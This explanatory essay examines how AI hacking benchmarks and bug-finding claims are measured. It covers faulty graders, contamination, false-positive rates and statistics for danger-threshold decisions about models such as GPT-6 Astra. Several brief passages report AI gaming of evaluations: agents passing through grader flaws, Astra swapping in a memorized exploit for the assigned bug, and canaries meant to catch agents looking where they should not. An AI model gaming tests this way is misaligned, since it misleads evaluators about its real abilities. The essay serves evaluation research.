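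In other tasks, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader used to search the database's log for the command that causes a pause, but a command can appear in the log without running. Agents now have to retrieve a particular piece of data to pass.

The first repair affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 percentage points. The second affected nine and lowered them by up to 32.5 points. The accompanying paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), gives the larger figure as 33% "in absolute terms", although its abstract omits those words. *CyberEvolver* (2026) estimates that the first repair lowered the best pass@5 score from 22.5% to 12.5%, a fall of 10 points, or 44% in relative terms.

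The post lists nine of the 40 tasks as affected by the second repair. Those nine are worth at most 22.5 points, so they can't alone explain a fall of 32.5 points in a score on all 40. The agents may have done worse on other tasks by chance in the rerun, or the repair may have affected more tasks than the post lists. *CyberEvolver* puts the fall in the best pass@5 score at about 45 points, which is even harder to explain. The old grader clearly gave false credit, but 32.5 points isn't a precise measure of how much.

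Version 2.0 also fixed several smaller problems, including two tasks in which a failed login counted as a success. *CyberEvolver* describes another flaw, in version 2.1. The grader for WordPress tasks looked for any change from the site's initial state, but it sometimes recorded that state before WordPress had finished setting up, so the site's own changes could earn the agent a pass.

Old versions also stay in use. In February 2026, seven months after the repairs, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% on 34 tasks from version 1.0. The model may well have solved most of the credited tasks legitimately, but its score isn't comparable with results from the repaired versions.

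### Cybench from 11-minute tasks to a perfect score

Cybench, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, was meant to last. They took 40 professional-level tasks from four recent competitions and recorded the fastest human team's time on each, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The best models solved only tasks that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less.

In April 2025, the top score on Princeton University's *Cybench Leaderboard* was 25%, from a single run of OpenAI's o3-mini. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) says the best scores rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 tasks it attempted ten times out of ten, and called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models.

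Other recent scores are much lower, mainly because the models and conditions differ. *CT0* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.5 and a model called alias3, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers weaker models that anyone can download.

| Source | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% (Mythos Preview) | 35 tasks, average of ten runs |
| *CT0* | 85% (alias3), 82% (GPT-5.5) | 33 tasks, best of three runs, up to $40 per task |
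| Milner and colleagues | 36% (median of six models) | one run, up to $3 |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | 17–27% (open models) | 40 tasks, best of ten runs |

GPT-5.5 was also one of the six models behind the 36% figure. A small budget, a different scaffold and tasks with broken networks can make a saturated test look difficult. Alias3 and GPT-5.5 are one task apart on Cybench, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models when they have plenty of resources. It can still separate weak models, or strong ones on a tight budget.

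The choice of k also affects how quickly a test saturates. Two months before the Mythos Preview results, Anthropic was still reporting pass@30 for its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.6. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 runs, so pass@30 can approach its maximum while the model is unreliable.

*CT0* avoids the saturation by scoring Cybench's 171 subtasks instead of whole tasks, with one attempt at each. The strongest comparison model scores 56.1% this way, so progress can be measured again, but answering guided questions is a different task from finding the flag without guidance.

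Grading errors can also lower scores. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong in its earlier results, so the scores it had published for older models were no longer comparable with the new ones.

Nobody knows how much of the perfect score comes from memory. Nearly half of the Cybench tasks were newer than the training data of most of the models originally tested, but newer models don't have that protection. The benchmark's code, including a solution script for every task, has been public since 2024. Mythos Preview's results on AISI's simulated network show real hacking skill, so memory is unlikely to explain the whole score. But a high score on Cybench now has the same weakness as one on LAVA-M, because developers have had years to tune their systems to the benchmark.

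### Fresh tasks, private tasks, canaries and trace review

Fresh tasks are the most obvious remedy. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. New tasks could come from live competitions, recently disclosed vulnerabilities or AI agents that write tasks for other agents. The last method is cheap, but an agent may write tasks that suit models similar to itself.

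When the tasks change each year, scores from different years no longer measure the same thing. If one model scores 60% on this year's tasks and its successor 70% on next year's, the successor may be better or the tasks may be easier. Testers could run the old model on the new tasks too, but companies retire old models. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their later experiment for this reason.

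Fresh tasks also make it harder to measure chance variation. A competition lasts a couple of days, and Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their live runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set. If scores rise on the stable set but not on the live one, contamination is a likely explanation.

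**Private tasks** can stay the same for years, so the organization that owns them can compare results over time. But outsiders can't run their own models on the tasks or look for mistakes. Cybench was created partly because AISI and OpenAI had CTF tests that nobody else could use. Ding and Wu could find the CyberGym passes that involved the wrong bug only because the tasks were public.

Adding **canaries** to a benchmark barely affects how well its scores can be compared. A canary string is a unique piece of text placed in a benchmark's files. If a model can reproduce it, the files were probably in its training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues want testers to also hide random values in the test environment, where an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent repeats one of these values, it has looked somewhere it shouldn't have, and its score can't be trusted.

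A canary string only gives a warning, and its absence proves little, because a model may have read a write-up that explains the solution but doesn't contain the string. Changing the flag for every run also helps, and CVE-Bench now generates its secrets when a test starts. A memorized or copied flag then fails, but a model can still use a memorized method.

**Trace review** lets testers keep the same tasks and discount the successes that an agent didn't earn. It is also the only one of these remedies that can correct old results, if someone saved the traces. But reviewed scores depend on the reviewer's rules. In the CTF-ABACUS data, whether reviewers credit worked-out answers changes the average score by about 8 points, so laboratories with different rules couldn't compare their results.

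Testers can also look for shortcuts before they publish a benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose giving an agent a budget, such as $10,000, and telling it to cheat. If the agent fails, cheating probably costs more than that, though it may still be possible. The budget would have to rise as models improve, and a benchmark that passed the check might fail it a year later.

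## Counting the bugs AI finds for defenders

A defender wants to find as many weaknesses as possible, while an attacker may need only one. The defender also has to check every report and needs fixes that work. Claims about AI for defense therefore depend on a system's recall, its precision and the quality of its patches. Recall is the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many bugs a real program contains.

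### The AI Cyber Challenge

Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting the bugs themselves. DARPA did so in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch bugs without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the competition's results. The scored part had 48 challenges from 24 open-source projects, with 63 planted bugs. Experts wrote most of these bugs by hand so that models couldn't have memorized them.

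A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a bug and three to six for a patch, depending on how fast it submitted them. It could gain or lose up to seven more by grouping its findings about a bug correctly or incorrectly. The organizers also reduced a challenge's total if many submissions were wrong. If r is the share of correct submissions, the examples that Zhang, Park and colleagues give fit the multiplier

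1 − (1 − r)⁴

If half of a system's submissions were wrong, it would lose only about 6% of its points, because 1 − 0.5⁴ is about 0.94. Volunteers who had to read one false report for every real one would probably judge it more harshly.

| Team | Final score | Share of patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% |
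| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% |

The other two teams scored 105.0 and 9.6. According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs and patched 43. They also found 25 bugs that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of those.

Teams with a higher share of correct patches did not always score higher. Shellphish came fifth although all its patches were correct. Theori came third with mostly wrong patches, and would have come second without its accuracy penalty.

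### What one run per team can show

Each system ran only once in the final, and Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to crashes and other engineering failures. One challenge, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring around that point, probably because their disks filled up. Lacrosse, which placed last, ran out of memory and left behind more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single planted bug.

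A system's results on the 48 challenges depend on one another. If a system crashes a third of the way through, that one failure causes the zeros on all the later challenges. A margin of error that treats the challenges as 48 independent trials would therefore make the scores look far too certain. Only more runs of the whole contest could show how often each system would break down.

The server outages in Erdem's experiment had nothing to do with the model. DARPA, however, wanted to test reliability as well, so it was fair to count the crashes against the teams. The scores measure how well each system worked that week, but they are much weaker evidence of which team had the best method for finding bugs.

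To separate the two, Zhang, Park and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing on the same bugs, in three runs of up to six hours per test program. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 bugs, including 30 of the 40 in C code but only four of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven competing systems each found seven to 16 bugs that fuzzing missed. This is good evidence that language models added something, since the fuzzer had three tries under ideal conditions and each team had only one.

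### Patches that pass every test

A patch can stop a crash without repairing the bug. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organizers therefore checked the submitted patches by hand after the contest.

Zhang, Park and colleagues measured how much this matters. For each planted bug, they gave two AI agents an input that triggered it and three separate runs to try to fix it. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still compiled, the input no longer triggered the bug and the program passed its own tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed.

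Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 bugs (84%), but the experts rejected 20 of those patches, which lowered its success rate to 52%. They also rejected 26 of the 57 passing patches from a simpler agent. The difference between the agents could easily be due to chance, but both results show that automatic checks aren't enough.

Some of the rejected patches put an arbitrary limit on a loop instead of fixing the mistake that made it run forever. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors. Another removed a line that released memory, which created a new bug.

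*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) recommends that agents check their patches by trying to trigger the original bug again and running the program's tests. It rightly calls this a minimum requirement, since the wrong patches in the competition study passed the same kind of checks. The more accurate teams also tried several inputs for each bug, fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes or had a model review the patch.

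### FuzzingBrain V2

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor to Fuzzing Brain, the contest's fourth-placed system, on the contest's 40 bugs in C and C++. The successor found 36. In the final, Team Atlanta had found 29 of the 40 and the original Fuzzing Brain had found 14.

But the new system had a much easier job. Sheng and colleagues told it which test program and sanitizer would reveal each bug. Wireshark alone has 47 test programs, so this removed a lot of searching. The system also didn't have to keep dozens of challenges running for six days. It used models released after the contest, so contamination is harder to rule out than it was in the final.

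The comparison with Claude Code is more informative because Claude Code had the same hints, plus up to two hours of human guidance per challenge. It found 26 bugs. Sheng and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see what each contributed. Without the tools that trace a program as it runs, the system found 28 bugs instead of 36, and one of the 12 hardest instead of nine. Without its background fuzzer, it found 35, but a difference of one bug means little when each version has only one reported result.

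Sheng and colleagues then searched current software for new bugs. Their abstract reports 29, all confirmed and fixed, but the table in the paper lists 41 found, 26 confirmed by developers and 23 fixed. A headline about "bugs found by AI" could use any of these numbers.

### What the 271 Firefox bugs were

The best-known count of this kind comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In April 2026, its post *The zero-days are numbered* reported that Firefox 150 fixed 271 "vulnerabilities" found with Claude Mythos Preview. A more detailed post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), calls them "bugs" and explains the count.

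Engineers fixed all 271 bugs, so this figure is much better than a count of crashes or unchecked reports. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A low rating can mean a crash that harms nobody. Mozilla usually bases a high rating on the type of memory error, without testing whether an attacker could exploit it. Firefox also has several layers of defense, so a single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to break into it.

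Counting CVEs would have given a very different answer. Mozilla grouped the 316 bugs that its own team had found for Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers. (The extra 45 came from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.) Conversely, one flaw in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP has two CVE numbers in Anthropic (2026), a public list of bugs that Claude models have found in open-source software.

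Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423. Mozilla's team found 111 beyond the 271, roughly a third each with Mythos Preview, other models, and older methods such as fuzzing. The increase is far too large to be chance, and each fix took an engineer's time, so the benefit to Firefox looks real.

The 271 bugs show that the model was useful, but they can't be used to calculate its precision because Mozilla doesn't report how many of the model's reports its engineers rejected.

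The same applies to an earlier project with Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports, which contained 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity. At least some of the other 90 reports were also of real bugs. Mozilla had encouraged the team to send every crashing test case, even if they weren't sure it mattered for security, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that Mozilla found over ten times more vulnerabilities in the project with Mythos Preview than in the one with Opus 4.6. The counts are correct, but other things changed along with the model. Between the projects, Mozilla built its own system for running many searches in parallel, and over 100 people contributed code to the later effort. To measure the difference between the models, Mozilla would have to run both through the same system, with the same budget,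 on the same version of Firefox.

### Hits, misses and false reports

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan published an unusually complete set of counts. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel, containing a bug he had already found himself, and ran the model 100 times. It found the bug in eight runs, reported no bug in 66 and gave a false report in 28. (These numbers add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.)

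By these counts, eight of 36 reports were correct, a precision of 22%. A user who didn't know about the bug would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding it, and would get about eight false reports in those runs. More runs raise the chance of finding the bug but don't increase the share of reports that are correct.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the bug in three of its 100 runs. Even with 100 runs each, the difference between three and eight isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.2), because hits were so rare.

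When Heelan gave o3 more of the code, about 12,000 lines, it found the known bug in only one of 100 runs. But while reading the other reports, he noticed that one described a second, previously unknown bug. An automatic grader that looked only for the known bug would have marked that report as false.

These models are now old. A newer but much smaller check comes from the data-transfer tool curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code with Mythos Preview. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, and his security team decided that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already describes.

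One out of five is a precision of 20%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%. The result also depends on what one counts. The scan described about twenty bugs in all, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. The model was apparently good at finding bugs in curl but not at judging which were security problems.

Stenberg's check doesn't show how many bugs the model missed, because curl's developers don't have a complete list of curl's bugs. Heelan could count misses because he was testing for a bug he already knew about. But known bugs may be in a newer model's training data. Ben Asher and colleagues ran into this problem when Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox vulnerabilities. They switched to searching for new bugs, which the model couldn't have memorized, but then they couldn't measure what share of the existing bugs it found. Planting new bugs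 in the code avoids both problems, though planted bugs may not resemble the ones developers make by accident.

### Why rare bugs make for false alarms

Precision depends on how common bugs are as well as on the quality of the tool. Suppose a tool flags 90% of the functions that contain a vulnerability and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 functions, it would give these results:

| Vulnerable functions | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
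|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The tool is equally good in every row. It looks excellent on a test set in which half the functions are vulnerable, but it would be close to useless on well-kept software. Any claim about precision therefore needs to come with a description of the code tested. For the same reason, a tool's precision tends to fall as developers fix the bugs it finds.

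This may help explain the result for curl, where other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the months before the Mythos scan. As Stenberg acknowledges, those tools had easier bugs to find, so the result is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview is worse than they are.

A second check can greatly improve precision. With 100 vulnerable functions in 10,000, the odds that a random function is vulnerable are 1 to 99. A report from the tool multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18, which gives 18 to 99, or the 15% precision shown in the table. A second check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and bring precision to 77%.

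This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Security* that two automatic scorers for attacks on AI models are worth little more than one if their errors are closely correlated. Asking a model to confirm its own report may therefore achieve little. Running a test case is better, because a crash doesn't depend on the model's opinion. Mozilla found that false positives made its early experiments with language models impractical, and says that tools that create and run test cases solved the problem.

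FuzzingBrain V2 narrows its candidate bugs in several stages. Its first agent marked 1,030 distinct suspicious places in the code, and the system eventually triggered 36 bugs, or about one for every 29 places. A second agent kept 96 of the places, which included 35 of the 36 bugs. The final stage counted a bug only if an input caused a crash. Sheng and colleagues report 97% recall for the second agent, but this covers only bugs that the system eventually found, so it leaves out any that the agent wrongly discarded and that never turned up later.

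A tool that is easy to set up can still take a lot of staff time if it produces many false reports. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI tested several models on a copy of its own cloud platform. Having a model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports labeled "high" or "critical". But many of these described deliberate choices or problems that AISI had already dealt with elsewhere. AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took more human time than the others.

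### Who decides what is a real bug?

All these rates assume that somebody knows which reports are correct. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, by Risse, Liu and Böhme, shows that this assumption can fail badly in the data sets researchers use to train and test bug detectors. These data sets typically label single functions "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", often just because a security patch did or didn't change them. A patch may also change harmless functions, so some of the labels are wrong.

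Even a correct label may be impossible to work out from the function alone. For example, a function might copy text into a 100-byte space without checking the text's length. The program is safe if every caller checks the length first and vulnerable if one doesn't, but the function looks the same in both cases. Risse, Liu and Böhme found that almost all the functions they examined could not be judged without such context from outside the function.

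Detectors nevertheless scored well on these data sets. The researchers got high scores even from a simple program that used only how often each word occurred in a function, which can't be enough to understand a bug. The detectors were probably picking up accidental differences between the two groups of functions.

Current tools can usually read the whole program, which solves the problem of missing context. But someone still has to judge whether the bugs they report are real, and the answer depends on who judges. By November 2, 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible bugs in open-source software. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real.

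That is an impressive result, but it doesn't mean 94.2% of all 37,966 are real, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes bugs that look severe. The 6,009 also include bugs others had already reported and bugs the developers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code.

Severity is harder to agree on. In May, Anthropic gave results for 1,752 bugs that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers considered 90.6% of them real, but only 62.4% both real and high or critical. The software's developers seem to be stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at published bugs that both Claude and the developers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers had rated 51.3% that way.

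Garrity also doubts Anthropic's figure for real bugs, because the company's public record contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, since an entry can count as withdrawn just because someone edited its details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). But duplicates were a real problem, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the bugs it had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

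After this correction, Anthropic had reported 5,087 bugs to developers, who had fixed 629. The number of fixes is probably the hardest of these figures to inflate, but it is a poor measure of how many reports were correct, because many developers haven't had time to deal with the reports.

### How many bugs are left?

Mozilla hopes that AI will eventually find all the bugs in software like Firefox, since "the defects are finite". To tell how close they are to that goal, developers need to estimate how many bugs remain undiscovered. For fuzzing, Böhme borrowed a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. If many species turn up only once in the survey, it probably missed many more.

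Suppose ten scans of a program find 14 different bugs, and six of these appear in only one scan each. Then

expected new bugs in the next scan ≈ bugs seen in exactly one scan / number of scans = 6/10 = 0.6

To see why, imagine that the ten scans had happened in a random order. A bug found by only one scan would have a one in ten chance of being found in the last scan, where it would be new. With six such bugs, the last scan would find 0.6 new bugs on average. This is an estimate for the tenth scan, and the eleventh should find slightly fewer. It is also imprecise because it is based on only six bugs, and anything from about 0.2 to 1.3 would be plausible.

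An expected 0.6 new bugs doesn't mean that only 0.6 bugs are left. If three of the 14 bugs appeared in exactly two scans, another formula from ecology, by Anne Chao, estimates the minimum number still hidden:

(9/10) × 6² / (2 × 3) = 5.4

So there may be at least five more bugs, each hard to find, even if a scan finds nothing new.

Both estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The scans are independent and use the same model, settings and budget. An agent that knows about earlier findings, or a fuzzer that starts from the previous run's files, breaks this assumption.
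- The program doesn't change. If developers fix bugs between scans, the fixed bugs can't appear again, and new code may bring new bugs.
- Every report is correct. False alarms often appear only once, so they make it look as if more bugs remain.
- Deduplication works. If it splits one bug into two, each part may seem to be a separate rare bug.

Even when all of this holds, the estimates cover only bugs that this kind of scan can find. If a scanner never checks some part of the program, it will eventually stop finding new bugs and the estimate will fall toward zero, even if that part contains dozens of bugs that a better model might find.

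The published Firefox counts don't allow such an estimate, because Mozilla reports only totals, not which scans found each bug, and it fixes bugs while scanning continues. But it could scan one version of Firefox ten times with the same settings and record the bugs each scan finds. Developers could then use the results to decide whether to pay for an eleventh scan or try a different tool.

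## Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

A model that finds bugs for defenders can also find them for attackers, so some AI companies have defined levels of hacking skill that call for stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. No earlier OpenAI model had been rated above "High".

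### The threshold and the tests

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

An exploit uses a flaw to let an attacker do something, such as run their own code. A hardened system has extra defenses that make its flaws difficult to exploit. The definition contains no numbers, so somebody has to judge how many systems count as "many".

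OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments. The scores below come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

| Test | Tasks | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, newer bugs | 20 recent bugs in the same engine | 39.0% | 5.5% |
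| ExploitGym | 869 known bugs in various programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 bugs to find in JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | 262 programs to analyze without source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | the same 262 programs | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, nearly all with unknown bugs | 45.5% | 4.5% |

OpenAI calculated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench by combining five attempts at each bug. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploiting a bug into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. The agent gets a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. Astra got full credit for a bug if any attempt ran the attacker's code. Otherwise, it got credit for the share of the 16 capabilities that appeared in at least one attempt.

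A score of 100% means that Astra succeeded at least once in five attempts on every bug. If all 41 bugs were equally hard, a model that succeeded in only 56% of its attempts would have an even chance of a perfect score.

OpenAI also suspects that Astra scored higher because it remembered bugs from its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled a different published one and used that instead. To avoid this, OpenAI built the second version from bugs disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Contamination does not account for the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the second version requires working exploits against official Chrome releases, which some of its bugs may not allow.

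The expert assessments matched the threshold's wording more closely. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a browser and on the kernel, or core, of an operating system, with web access and up to 64 copies of the model as helpers. The experts could check the results and keep the test safe, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. In the browser test, Astra chained several unknown flaws together and broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the public release's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

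A security company's results were more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the main test is FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted bugs. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. Even if the two models had solved entirely different challenges, so large a gap would arise by chance only about twice in a million experiments (assuming the challenges are independent). But most of the harder challenges remained unsolved:

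| Predicted difficulty | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so predicted difficulty didn't match real difficulty very well. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did exploit a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack.

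### When one success is enough

The fuzzing audit's rules are meant for comparing averages, so they don't fit decisions about danger thresholds very well. Those decisions depend on whether a model can do something at all. If Astra breaks into a hardened browser once and experts confirm it, Astra can do it, even if later runs fail. Further runs would measure how often it succeeds.

Lee and Brumley reason this way when they combine several attempts at each bug. They call it a "capability-ceiling question" and report reliability separately.

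Exploits also differ from most test results because an attacker can keep them. Once a model has written a working exploit for a popular browser, the attacker can use it on many computers without running the model again. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts may be almost as dangerous as one that succeeds every time, if the attacker can make 50 attempts.

This is why Irregular's failures don't cancel out OpenAI's successes. The two organizations tested different targets under different conditions, and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. If only Irregular had run tests, a reader might reasonably have concluded that Astra couldn't defeat a fully hardened system.

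A success still has to match what the threshold describes. Astra's first browser exploit didn't quite qualify, because some defenses were missing. An exploit for an old browser version with a published bug wouldn't qualify either, because the threshold is about unknown flaws.

The word "many" is harder to apply. OpenAI describes one browser and one kernel in its expert assessments, and two successes alone can't show that a model can break into many such systems. Astra also exploited unknown flaws in a database system, on a mobile device and in most of the runtimes in Sandbox Bench, which strengthens the case, but not all of those targets were fully hardened. OpenAI's conclusion seems reasonable only if "many" can mean a handful of varied targets, and the framework leaves that unclear.

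### Comparisons between models: Mythos 5.1 and Kimi K3

Other organizations have described a model's hacking skill mainly by comparing it with other models. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the tests in the card. Two months earlier, Anthropic had ranked Opus 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 and given it nearly the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5.

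The audit's rules fit much better when a company chooses safeguards by asking whether a new model is more capable than an old one, because the company then needs enough trials and tasks to detect a difference. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, about as many as Cybench, so a score near 50% has a similar margin of error, about ±15 percentage points. With a margin that wide, two models could look equal even if one is considerably more dangerous.

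Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and compared it with other models. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives 95% confidence intervals in its charts. The interval for Kimi K3's overall cyber skill is wider than those for other models because the estimate comes from ExploitBench alone.

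Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not run an attacker's code on any of the 41 bugs, while the best models did so on 20 on average. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, are less conclusive. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable models did so in six and seven. Fisher's test gives p-values of 0.06 and 0.02 for these differences, so the completions alone would be borderline evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker.

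The single completion was still enough for the two institutes to conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. They could easily have missed this capability. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail about 35% of the time.

### What a run of failures can rule out

Trials matter most when testers want to say that a model is safe. One success can prove that a model has an ability, but failures, however many, can only put an upper limit on its success rate.

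If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p is about 26%. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% error on the upper side, because a lower limit isn't needed here. If the model fails all n attempts for a larger n, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit.

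| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

Rates this low occur in practice. *Firefox 147*, a summary of an Anthropic test, covers 250 attempts to exploit crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved full code execution in two of them (0.8%). A random sample of ten of these attempts would have missed both successes 92% of the time.

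A model that succeeds only 1% of the time can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry cheaply. Lee and Brumley spent an average of $51 per attempt running GPT-5.5 with their own scaffold. At a 1% success rate, an attacker would need 100 attempts on average, costing about $5,100. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these bugs, so the attacker could make a profit even with a model this unreliable. The attacker can also test every attempt on a private copy of the browser, so failed attempts don't alert anyone.

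The row for 100 failures illustrates a general problem. Even if all of the testers' attempts failed, an attacker who makes the same number of attempts could still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the formula sets the upper limit at the success rate where n attempts all fail 5% of the time.

Testers therefore need to make many more attempts than the attacker would. Suppose they want 95% confidence that an attacker with m attempts has at most a 10% chance of success. The number of failures they need is

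n = m × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28 × m

For an attacker with ten attempts, that means 285 failures in a row. With 100 attempts, it means more than 2,800, which would cost about $145,000 at $51 each.

The limit also applies only to the target the testers used. For example, Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but if those seven are a fair sample, its success rate on challenges of that kind could still be as high as 35%.

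### Why 299 failures may mean very little

All these calculations assume that the testers' set-up brings out the model's full ability, but a success rate depends on both the model and the set-up. Suppose an exploit takes at least 400 turns and the testers stop every attempt at 300. All 299 attempts will fail and the formula will give an upper limit of 1%, even though an attacker who allows 500 turns might succeed half the time.

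Similarly, OpenAI attributes Sol's score of 5.5% on the newer version of ExploitBench to a limit of 300 turns. The model scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

The scaffold matters too, and no single set-up works best for every model. GPT-5.5 never ran an attacker's code in Lee and Brumley's main set-up, but it did so on one bug when they ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own tool. They also tried prompting models during the attempt, for example by telling them to keep going when they stopped early. This increased the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 reached the benchmark's middle level from 13 to 22, but reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to eight, partly because more attempts ended in technical errors.

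Refusals can also hide ability. In one of its biology tests, OpenAI set the danger threshold at 80%, the level of human experts. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. This probably overstates the model's ability, but when claiming that a model is safe, it is better to overestimate its ability than to underestimate it.

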